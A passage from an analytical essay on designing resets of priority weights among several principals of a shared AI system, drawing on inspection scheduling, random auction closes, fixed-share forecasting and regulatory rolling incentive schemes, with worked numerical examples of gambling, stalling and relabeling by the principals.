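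When both purposes matter, the best rule can combine fixed and random dates. After each inspection, the regulator waits for a set period and then inspects with some fixed probability. If it doesn't inspect then, the next inspection arrives at a constant hazard rate. Random dates work better when inspections are expensive. Fixed dates work better when they are cheap, probably because the regulator will then inspect often for its own information, which already gives firms enough reason to work.

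The choice between fixed and random dates can also depend on the agent's task. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, summarize a result for inspectors who can commit to a schedule: fixed dates work best when the agent must achieve a breakthrough, and random dates work best when it must avoid a breakdown. This is because an inspection deters shirking only if the project is still running when the inspector arrives.

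An inventor who shirks makes a breakthrough less likely, so the project tends to last longer. An inspection scheduled well ahead therefore still deters the inventor, and the inspector may never have to carry it out, because an honest inventor might succeed first. A guard who shirks at a nuclear plant may cause an accident that ends the project before a distant inspection. The guard therefore gives that inspection little weight, so the inspector must keep an immediate visit possible at all times. If shirking prolongs a project by delaying breakthroughs as much as it shortens one by causing accidents, and inspections detect all past shirking, neither a known date nor a random one has an advantage.

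In a shared AI system, the closest match to these inspections is an audit of a principal's reports or data. The theory favors random audits when several companies share a security system and one may neglect the data needed to prevent a breach, and scheduled reviews when they share a research system and each has promised work towards a discovery. A reset that recalculates weights from principals' current contributions is partly a way to gather information. It can follow a calendar if the contributions are hard to fake and change slowly.

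A principal that expects an audit soon has more reason to be honest, but one that expects a full reset to fixed shares soon has less, because the reset will cancel its losses. Principals should therefore avoid using the same random draw to schedule both. They could audit reports often and reset weights rarely, each at its own constant hazard rate.

Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which companies that received random safety inspections from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected companies. The experiment shows that the inspections helped, but it doesn't compare random dates with scheduled ones, so we can't tell from it how much the timing matters.

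### Random endings in exchanges and auctions

Stock exchanges offer better evidence on timing, because many set the closing price by auction and some randomize when the auction ends. The Hong Kong exchange ran a closing auction with a fixed deadline from May 2008 to March 2009. Suen and Wan (2010) report in *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions* that on March 9, 2009, a trader placed an order to sell more than 4.7 million shares in the bank HSBC two seconds before the deadline. The price fell from 37 to 33 Hong Kong dollars, and the next morning it opened at 37.25.

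Suen and Wan studied 39 large companies. The biggest burst of trading in the final minute came in the last five seconds on 22.2% of company-days during the auction period, compared with 12.5% in the year before and 15.0% in the year after. These late bursts were more likely on days when certain derivatives expired and their value could depend on the closing price. This suggests that manipulation caused part of the difference.

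The comparison doesn't show that random dates solve the problem. In the other two years, the exchange used what it called a random closing procedure, which took the median of five prices at known times in the last minute, and it limited price changes much more tightly. The auction prices reflected market information better on average, despite the manipulation. Park, Suen and Wan (2022), in *Call auction design and closing price manipulation*, report that Hong Kong reintroduced the auction in 2016 with added protection against manipulation.

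Research on genuine random endings is more favorable. *How should we ring the closing bell?* (Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues, 2022) compared closing rules on 45 exchanges, using data on 11,586 stocks for 500 trading days before and after each rule change. Closing auctions with a random ending increased the value of daily trading and reduced the effect of closing trades on prices. Rules that limited price swings, or extended the auction when the price moved too far, helped more. The equivalent in a shared system might be a cap on how much one observation can change a weight. With a cap of 0.05, a single coin toss couldn't raise A's weight from 0.4 to a majority.

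*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) covers three equity markets that began ending their auctions at random times. Sudden price distortions at the end became less likely, and prices less volatile. Traders on the one exchange with suitable data also changed when they placed, amended and canceled their orders. This fits the mathematical model in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024), in which a random closing time and well-chosen fees lead a strategic trader to send orders earlier.

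Brazil's federal government used random endings in its online procurement auctions, in which firms compete to offer the lowest price. According to *Procuring Firm Growth*, each auction ended at a random time within 30 minutes, and neither the firms nor the auctioneer knew when. Terziani (2025) writes in *Internal Economies of Scale in Small Firms* that the system was equally likely to pick any of the 1,800 seconds. The chance that an auction still open would close in the next minute therefore rose from 3.3% at the start to 20% with five minutes left and 100% in the final minute.

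Szerman found in *Public procurement auctions* that this random close did not prevent late bidding. A firm may wait early in the window, when the risk of a sudden close is small, to avoid provoking its rivals into lower bids. The rising hazard rate isn't necessarily the cause, since it should push firms to bid sooner as the end approaches. In *Auction Length and Prices*, De Oliveira, Fabregas Masllovet and Fazekas report a concern that auctions may close too early and favor firms whose software bids automatically. A principal whose AI agent can respond at every step would have a similar advantage over one whose agent needs a person's approval.

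These markets show that people act differently when they don't know the exact end. The comparison with priority weights is strongest for last-second changes to a record. It is weaker for gambles, because a trader usually wants an order to count at the close, while A wants the reset to cancel its loss. Most of these endings vary by only minutes, so they provide little evidence about resets that could come weeks apart.

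### Leaks and control of the draw

If the system picks a date at the start of the interval and stores it, one principal may find it. This can be worse than a public date, because the others don't know that they need to protect themselves. If A learns that no ordinary decisions remain before the reset, A gains 50 on average by claiming certainty, while B still believes that the gamble isn't worth taking.

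If the system draws a new lot at each step, there is no stored reset date for anyone to steal. At a hazard rate of 0.05, it can draw a number from 1 to 20 and reset only if the number is 1. Before each draw, the system should lock all reports and decisions for that step. It should then apply the result immediately, because even a short gap between the draw and the reset could leave time for hundreds of automated decisions.

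Whoever runs the draw could still cheat by repeating it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 and the operator can secretly discard one result at each step. To delay a reset, the operator redraws whenever one comes up, which cuts the hazard rate to 0.01 and raises the expected number of ordinary decisions before a reset from 9 to 99. To hasten a reset, the operator redraws whenever none comes up, which raises the hazard rate to 0.19 and lowers the expected number to about four. A few unusually long or short intervals would not prove cheating, because an honest draw can also produce them.

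Achim and Knoepfle show that secrecy can undermine a random schedule even when nobody wants a particular date. In their model, inspections are expensive and the inspector can't commit to carrying them out. If the dates are random, the inspector can skip an inspection and claim that the draw didn't call for it. Random inspections would cost the inspector less than predictable ones if it could commit to them, but without that commitment they have no advantage for it.

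One remedy they suggest is to separate planning from execution. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator BaFin schedules audits, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, carries them out. Since the planner doesn't bear the cost of an audit, it has no reason to skip one. Public records can also help when an inspector oversees many independent agents, because anyone can check whether the inspector examines the promised share of them. A shared system with a handful of principals and a few resets a year would produce too few cases for that check.

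If the draw is public, anyone can confirm that each reset was due and that the operator hasn't skipped any. The principals could agree in advance on a source of public random numbers, the exact time to read it and a rule for turning the number into a decision. For example, the system could reset if the last two digits of the number are 00 to 04, which gives a hazard rate of 0.05. The source should publish at times that no principal controls, and whoever runs it should have no stake in the weights.

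Principals who trust no outside source can make the draw together:

1. Each principal chooses a number from 0 to 19 and publishes a sealed version, using a cryptographic method that hides the number but prevents a later change.
2. The system locks all reports and decisions for the step.
3. Everyone reveals their number. The system adds them, divides the total by 20 and resets if the remainder is 0.

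If even one principal chooses at random and keeps its number secret, the others can't predict or control the remainder. But the last principal to reveal can see what the result will be and claim that its file is lost. This lets it block any reset if a missing number cancels the draw, or call one at will if a missing number triggers a reset. The principals could replace the missing number with one from a public source that publishes only after the deadline for revealing, and fine whoever failed to reveal.

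### Unlucky gaps and the need for notice

Even an honest draw can produce intervals that are much too short or too long. At a hazard rate of 0.05, which was low enough to stop both gambles and stalling, about 23% of resets come within the first five steps, leaving the weights little time to track accuracy. In 25% of intervals, at least 27 ordinary decisions come before the reset. With one alert per decision, that is enough for the weaker security firm's weight to fall below 0.1. A fixed interval equal to the average length would end before the weight fell that far.

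A quiet period after each reset prevents very short gaps between resets without encouraging gambles. If no reset can happen for ten steps and the hazard rate is constant afterwards, the expected wait for the next reset is longer during the quiet period than after it. The inspection rule in Varas and colleagues also makes an inspection more likely at the end of the quiet period. A reset schedule should leave that out, because principals would know in advance when a reset was unusually likely.

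To prevent very long gaps, the principals could force a reset after a maximum number of steps. This brings back a last period, but they seldom reach it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 and the system forces a reset after 100 ordinary decisions. A firm then gains from reporting 76% only in about the last 35 decisions, and fewer than 4% of intervals get that far. The weaker firm could still spend many steps with almost no influence, so the maximum doesn't solve weight collapse. A lower maximum protects that firm better, but more intervals then reach the last period.

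Random dates also make planning harder. A firm may not want to hire staff for a project that the system could drop after tomorrow's draw. The system can plan with expected weights if it knows the hazard rate. If B's weight would otherwise stay at 0.7, its expected weight ten steps from now is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.62. But an average doesn't help a principal much if its project needs a particular weight to survive. Such a project needs a contract that protects it across resets, which leaves less for each reset to change.

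Announcing the reset date in advance would make planning easier, but it would also create a known deadline. With five steps' notice, the gambles and rushes that the random draw prevented could return for those five steps. The principals could ban irreversible decisions during the notice period. Unlike the freeze before a fixed reset, this freeze would start at a time nobody could foresee, so B couldn't rush to act before it. The other drawbacks of a freeze would remain.

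Renegotiation rounds need more notice than automatic resets. A company's board can't approve new weights within minutes of a draw, and a government may need its legislature's consent. A surprise round would also favor whichever principal had its negotiators ready. A fixed calendar is therefore usually better for bargaining.

Principals can still randomize the audits that feed into a round. In the earlier example, A spent 5 to reduce B's fallback just before an audit and gained 10 in the talks. If the audit has a 10% chance of happening at each step and the damage lasts only one step, A still spends 5 but gains only 1 on average. Randomizing doesn't help if the damage is permanent, as when A deletes data that B would need to run its own system.

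## Resetting part of the weights, or a few at a time

A known reset date makes planning easier, but it also tells a principal when its losses of weight are about to disappear. The principals can keep the known date and leave part of each loss in place by using a partial reset:

$$w_i'=(1-s)\,w_i+s\,b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is principal *i*'s weight before the reset, $b_i$ is its starting share, $w_i'$ is its new weight and $s$ is the reset strength. Each reset shrinks the gap between a weight and its starting share by the fraction $s$. With $s = 0.5$, a weight of 0.10 with a starting share of 0.50 rises to 0.30 at the first reset and, if nothing else changes it, to 0.40 at the second.

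### Gambles that cost something after the reset

In the base example, A has a weight of 0.4 and falsely claims to be certain of heads to win an irreversible decision. If a full reset follows immediately (*k* = 0), A gains 50 on average and loses nothing. After a partial reset, a wrong call still hurts A in the next period. Suppose that period has ten ordinary decisions and the weights stay fixed throughout.

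At a reset strength of 0.5, an honest A starts the next period with a weight of 0.45, and each ordinary decision is worth 67.1 to it. If A claims certainty, it starts with 0.536 after heads and 0.25 after tails, and each decision is worth 61.6 on average. A gains 50 from the gamble but loses about 55 over ten decisions, so it does better by being honest. At a strength of 0.6, A loses only about 41, so it comes out ahead by gambling. The break-even strength is about 0.53.

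These figures cover only one period, but a partial reset also affects later ones. At a strength of 0.6, A loses another 14 from the gamble in the period after next, which is enough to make the gamble not worth taking. If A cares equally about all later periods, it gains from claiming certainty only when the strength is above about 0.65. A principal that plans to leave the system soon will use the lower threshold.

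The careful gamble is harder to stop. At half strength, A loses about 12 over the next ten decisions by reporting 76%, and about 22 over all later periods. At a strength of 0.3, the total loss rises to about 54, so a patient A would report honestly. If A looks only one period ahead, no strength is low enough to deter it, because it would lose only 32 over ten ordinary decisions even if there were no reset.

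### Threats, stalling and rushing

A partial-strength reset also reduces the immediate reward for a threat. In the earlier example, A gives up 5 to cut B's fallback, which raises A's share of the benefits from 50 to 60. If the round moves the weights only halfway to the negotiated ones, A's weight rises to 0.55 instead of 0.60. A's gain then falls from 10 to 5, which only offsets the 5 it gave up.

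If the weights move only halfway to the agreed target, A could compensate by bargaining for a more extreme target. If the whole system stops when talks fail, A can hold out for a weight of 0.70, and moving halfway there from 0.50 gives it 0.60 as before. The principals can prevent this by keeping half of the benefits under the old weights, whether or not talks succeed, and bargaining only over the other half. Each fallback is then half as large, and so is the gain from reducing one.

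The gain also lasts longer than it would after a full-strength round. If later rounds aim at equal weights again, A's extra benefit is 5 in the first period, 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third, and the total approaches 10. A patient principal would therefore still make the threat, though it would be less likely to gamble. The principals need to know whether threats or gambles are the greater danger before they rely on partial strength.

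A partial reset weakens the incentives to delay or rush decisions. In the example where A has 0.3 and B has 0.7, a full reset gives A a reason to stall for up to nine steps. A half-strength reset moves the weights only to 0.4 and 0.6, and A then stalls for at most five steps. One step before the half-strength reset, B would accept a loss of about 19% from rushing, compared with 32% before a full reset.

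A half-strength reset also makes it easier to reach a deal that prevents the rush. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, a full reset increases A's power by 15.75 in one step, more than the 10 that the two sides could save by agreeing. A half-strength reset increases it by only 7.2, so a deal is possible.

### What the weaker principal gives up

A weak reset leaves the less accurate principal with less influence than a full reset does. Suppose its odds, meaning its weight divided by the other principal's, fall fourfold in each period between resets, which would take about 17 alerts in the security example. With full resets, its weight falls from 0.50 just after one reset to 0.20 just before the next.

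With half-strength resets, the weight also falls from 0.50 to 0.20 in the first period, but the reset lifts it only to 0.35. It falls to 0.12 in the second period, rises to 0.31, and soon alternates between about 0.30 after each reset and 0.10 before the next. The table lists this range alongside what A loses by claiming certainty just before the reset.

| Reset strength | Cost of the gamble over the next ten decisions | Weaker principal's weight just after a reset | Its weight just before the next reset |
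|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 103 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 41 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 23 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

How much this matters depends on the decisions. In the cake example, Bob needs a weight of at least 1/3 to get half a cake. If half-strength resets never lift him above 0.30, he gets no cake even on the day after a reset. The principals should therefore compare the upper end of the range with the weights at which the system's choices change.

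They could also do weak resets more often. If half-strength resets come twice as often, so that the odds fall only twofold between them, the weaker principal's weight stays between 0.22 and 0.36. Its lowest weight is slightly higher than with full resets at the old interval. But each period has only five ordinary decisions, and the total loss from claiming certainty over all later periods drops from about 99 to about 50, so A would roughly break even.

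### A small reset at every step

Taking this further leads to a very weak reset at every step, a rule that forecasting researchers have long used and call fixed share. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) describes a program that combines the predictions of several "experts" when different experts are best at different times. The program keeps a weight for each expert and updates it after every outcome, like a shared system whose weights follow accuracy.

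Under the simplest form of the rule, which Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, describe, each expert then gives up the same small fraction of its weight. The program pools these contributions and divides them equally among all the experts. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the result as

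$$(1-\alpha)\,v_j+\frac{\alpha}{d}$$

where $v_j$ is expert *j*'s weight after the ordinary update, $\alpha$ is the fraction shared and $d$ is the number of experts. This is the formula for a partial reset with equal starting shares and a strength of $\alpha$. Sharing about 6.7% at every step has the same effect as a half-strength reset every ten steps if nothing else changes the weights, because 0.933¹⁰ is roughly 0.5.

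Herbster and Warmuth were aiming for accuracy. They compared the program with somebody who, in hindsight, divides the sequence into segments and picks the best expert for each. If the best expert changes *k* times among *n* experts over ℓ steps, the program's extra loss is at most of the order of *k* log *n* + *k* log(ℓ/*k*). The program can keep up because no expert's weight falls so low that it takes very long to recover. After 100 alerts in the security example without sharing, Firm B needs 20 more false alerts than genuine ones to regain an equal weight. If the system shares 6.7% at every step, B's weight can't fall below about 0.033, and nine false alerts in a row are always enough.

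The rule also protects the weaker principal more evenly over time. If that principal's odds would otherwise fall to a quarter of their value every ten steps, its weight settles at about 0.20 instead of swinging between 0.30 and 0.10.

Every step is alike, so A has no reset date to exploit. Suppose the system shares 6.7% of the weights before each ordinary decision. If A claims certainty to win the irreversible decision, it has already lost about 54 after four ordinary decisions. If A reports 76% instead, it loses only about 34 in total, so this more careful gamble still leaves A better off. To prevent it, the system must share no more than about 4.6% per step, and at that rate the weaker principal's weight settles at about 0.15.

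Randomly timed full resets do slightly better than fixed share against the careful gamble, which they stopped at any hazard rate below about 5.9%. On average, the two methods remove A's loss equally fast, but a random reset leaves A with the whole loss until it happens, while fixed share reduces the loss at every step. In the example, A suffers most from very low weights, so fixed share deters it less. Fixed share has the practical advantage that nobody needs to run or check a lottery.

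### Fixed share compared with a floor

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also analyzed a rule that keeps every weight above a floor of $\alpha/d$. They proved nearly the same guarantee for it as for fixed share. A designer who cared only about accurate forecasts could use either.

However, the floor and fixed share create different incentives. When A is at a floor of 0.1 that replaces its underlying weight, as in the earlier example, a false claim of certainty about a fair coin raises its average weight to 0.141. With a 6.7% share instead of the floor, the same claim gives A 0.203 on heads and 0.033 on tails, for an average of 0.118, which is less than the 0.127 an honest report would have left it with. Fixed share reduces the gain and the loss from a false report by the same proportion, whereas the floor removes only the loss.

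These guarantees don't show that principals would report honestly. The experts in the forecasting models have no stake in their own weights, and the proofs concern only how well the program predicts. A principal may accept a worse shared forecast to gain more influence over a decision.

Bousquet and Warmuth also studied dividing the shared weight according to the experts' past weights instead of equally. They wanted to help a program whose best expert switches back and forth within a small group. Their main version counts recent weights more than old ones, and a simpler version uses the plain average. For priority weights, this would favor principals that were strong before. Firm B's average weight over the 100 alerts is only about 0.09 without resets, so using past weights would barely help it. A gambler would also benefit, because a brief rise in its weight would raise its average and so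 give it a larger share later.

The principals would still have to choose the fraction. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* proposes a way for the program to tune it from the data. In a shared system, automatic tuning could give principals another reason to distort their forecasts. If frequent changes in accuracy raise the fraction, a weak principal might make its accuracy look unstable. A fraction that the principals agree on at the start is less precise but harder to manipulate.

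Constant resets could also weaken the incentive to improve. Linhart, Radner and Sinden warn in *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation* (1991) that a regulated utility's incentive to raise productivity approaches zero as price reviews become continuous. Each review they consider takes away all the extra profit, so a company under continuous review could never keep any of it.

Resetting only a small share at each step removes a gain much more slowly. In the earlier example, B could spend 100 on data that raised its weight by 0.2, worth 20 per step. If the rise fades by 6.7% at each step, it is worth about 279 in total, so B buys the data. B would refuse only if the share reset at each step were more than about 17%. The warning therefore matters most for a strong reset at every step.

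### Rewards that last equally long

Some regulators let a company keep the profit from each cost saving for a fixed length of time, no matter when in the review period it makes the saving. Under an ordinary five-year price review, a company that cuts its costs at the start of year 4 keeps the extra profit for only two years. Under a rolling scheme, it keeps the profit for five years, two in the current period and three in the next. New Zealand's Commerce Commission and the Australian Energy Regulator have used such schemes, and the water regulator for England and Wales used them in two earlier price reviews.

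*Motivating Cost Reduction in Regulated Industries with Rolling Incentive Schemes* (Turner and Sappington, 2024) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model. A company can find one cost saving, in either half of a review period. It chooses how hard to look, and a higher chance of success costs more. Under the ordinary review, a company that finds a saving in the second half may hide it until the next period begins, because it would then keep the profit for two half-periods instead of one. If demand is steady, hiding pays when the company values profit half a period later at more than about 62% of the same profit today.

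In their main numerical example, Turner and Sappington obtained these results:

| Rule | Chance of a saving in the first half | Chance in the second half if none yet | Chance of a saving overall | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review, company can hide a saving | 62.8% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 1.427 |
| Ordinary review, company can't hide it | 74.1% | 45.0% | 85.8% | 1.670 |
| Rolling scheme | 54.1% | 82.5% | 92.0% | 1.555 |

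The rolling scheme encourages effort late in the period, as regulators intend, but it discourages early effort because a company that fails at first can still earn the full reward later. Customers also wait longer for lower prices. In the example, the rolling scheme makes a saving more likely but leaves customers worse off than an ordinary review in which the company can't hide savings.

A rolling scheme is therefore more useful when companies can hide savings and would gain by doing so. It also does better relative to an ordinary review when future benefits count for a lot, savings are hard to find and each brings little profit. When Turner and Sappington gave the company four or more chances in each period, the ordinary review did better, even if the company could hide a saving. The result reversed when the annual discount factor was above 0.95 or demand grew by more than 2% a year. They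 suggest that regular progress reports, which make hiding harder, may sometimes help customers more than a rolling scheme. They leave open whether random renewal of the review period would also discourage hiding.

A shared system could apply the same idea by calculating the weights at every step from the starting shares and the last ten observations. Each forecast would then affect the weights for only ten steps. B would gain 200 from its better data no matter when it bought them, so it would always have a reason to buy.

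The rule must treat losses the same way as gains. If a wrong claim of certainty leaves A with no weight for ten ordinary decisions, the gamble leaves A about 255 worse off. But if the system extends only gains past a full reset, A keeps a weight of 0.571 for ten more decisions after heads and returns to 0.5 after tails. The gamble just before the reset is then worth about 74, up from 50. Even if the rule treats gains and losses equally, each forecast must count for at least 16 ordinary decisions to prevent the 76% report.

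With a rolling record, each observation also drops out on a known date, which acts as a small reset. Suppose one bad forecast in the security system has lowered A's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, and that forecast drops out at the next step, returning the weight to 0.5. If a decision is worth 100 times A's weight to A and loses 5% of its value by waiting one step, A gets 47.5 by stalling and 40 by deciding now. Such stalls should be brief, but they could happen often.

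The comparison with utilities fits best where principals choose when to reveal an improvement. A firm with a better forecasting model might hold it back until after an ordinary reset, just as a utility hides a saving. One drawback of the rolling scheme should matter less here, because better forecasts immediately help the system plan for everyone, while a utility's customers have to wait for the price cut. But the utility in the model has no rivals, whereas a principal's weight depends on how its forecasts compare with those of others, so a delay could let a rival get ahead.

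### Glide paths

The principals could also spread a single reset over several steps. *Price Cap Path*, from the online reference Regulation Body of Knowledge, contrasts a one-off adjustment of utility prices with a glide path, which moves prices gradually to their new level. A glide path can preserve a company's incentive to control costs late in a review period, since the company keeps part of the benefit while prices adjust. Regulators also use glide paths to soften the effect on customers or share risk between customers and investors, according to the same reference's *Incentive Features and Other Properties*.

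Suppose the weights of A and B move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5 each over five equal steps. Just before the first step, B would accept a loss of about 10% to rush a decision through one step early, compared with 32% before a one-off reset. But A now has a reason to stall for all five steps, whereas it would wait only one step for a one-off reset. Its weight rises faster than the decision loses value, so it gets 38.7 by waiting until the end and less by settling earlier.

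A longer path solves this problem. If the path takes at least 13 steps, A's weight grows by less than the 5% lost with each step of delay, so A prefers to decide immediately. With a 13-step path, A also loses about 79 by falsely claiming certainty just before the path begins, which is more than the 50 it gains. With a five-step path, A loses only about 25 from the same claim and still comes out ahead.

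This works only if the principals fix the path in advance and nobody can change it. If the path can change partway through, each revision becomes another reset to argue over. Linhart and colleagues propose something similar for utilities, where the regulator sets a steady rate of price reduction regardless of what the company earns, and the company keeps whatever it saves beyond that.

A slow path also leaves the weaker principal short of influence for longer. In the 13-step version, A doesn't reach a weight of 0.4 until the seventh step. The principals could start the path earlier so that it ends on the original reset date, but the more accurate principal would then lose influence sooner.

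### Staggering by principal

Another way to avoid one large change is to reset some weights in, say, March and others in June. The arithmetic below only illustrates how such a schedule might work.

Staggering resets by principal requires at least three principals, because with two, any change to one weight changes the other. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and starting shares of 1/3 each. The system resets A first and scales the other two down in proportion. A rises to 0.333, C falls to 0.444 and B falls to 0.222, although B was already below its starting share. If B is reset next and C last, the final weights are 0.308 for A, 0.359 for B and 0.333 for C. The order still affects the weights after everyone has had a turn, so the principals will argue about it.

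A better rule takes the weight only from principals above their starting shares. On A's turn, C gives up 0.233 and B keeps its 0.3. On B's turn, C gives B the missing 0.033, and all three end with equal weights. C still has a reason to rush decisions before A's turn, when it will lose most of its advantage. In this example, staggering by principal splits the reset into steps but does little to reduce the largest rush.

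### Staggering by subject

The principals could instead keep separate weights for different subjects, such as security, purchasing and data storage, and reset them one at a time. With five equally important subjects, each reset affects only a fifth of the system's decisions. B can't gain by rushing everything through in the same week, and reviewers can concentrate on the subject whose reset is near.

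Staggering resets by subject leaves the old incentives in place within each subject. If A can win an irreversible purchasing decision just before the purchasing weights reset, the gamble won't affect its weight afterwards, even if the other subjects reset much later. Staggering limits how much is at stake at any one time, but it doesn't make a full reset safer for the decisions it covers. In subjects where large irreversible decisions are common, the principals could also have each reset move the weights only part of the way back.

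They would also have to agree on which subject each decision belongs to. Suppose the security weights have just returned to 0.5 each, while B still has 0.7 in purchasing. B will describe a contract for security software as a purchasing matter, which gives it 70 instead of 50 if the contract is worth 100. An operator can reduce this relabeling by classifying decisions before anyone knows which weights will favor whom, and by checking whether a principal keeps moving decisions into the subjects where it has more weight.

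### Trades between principals

Separate reset dates also make it easier to trade favors. Suppose B values a security decision at 100 and A values it at 40, while A values a later purchasing decision at 100 and B values it at 40. The system splits the benefits in proportion to the weights, which are equal in security and favor B 70 to 30 in purchasing. A therefore expects 20 from security and 30 from purchasing, or 50 in total, and B expects 50 and 28, or 78. If they agree to let B have its way in security and A in purchasing, each receives 100.

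B receives its part of the trade first, and if it then insists on its 0.7 in purchasing, it ends with 128 and A with 30. A will refuse the trade unless it trusts B or the system can enforce the deal. Recording both halves as one agreement would let the system carry out the purchasing half automatically, even if the weights have changed by then.

With more principals, a trade can harm somebody who isn't part of it. Suppose A's weight comes up for renegotiation in March and B's in June, and C could lose weight to either. B supports raising A's weight by 0.05 in March, and A does the same for B in June. If the system's benefits are worth 100 per step, A and B each gain 5 per step and C loses 10. A and B could also cooperate in a single round, but they would then have to divide their gains openly, and C could make one of them a better offer. With separate rounds, C sees only a small concession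 each time and may not recognize the trade until June.

C's best protection is a cap on how much weight a principal can lose over the whole cycle, as well as in any one round. A cycle limit of 0.05 would allow A's gain in March but block B's in June, so B would have less reason to help A.
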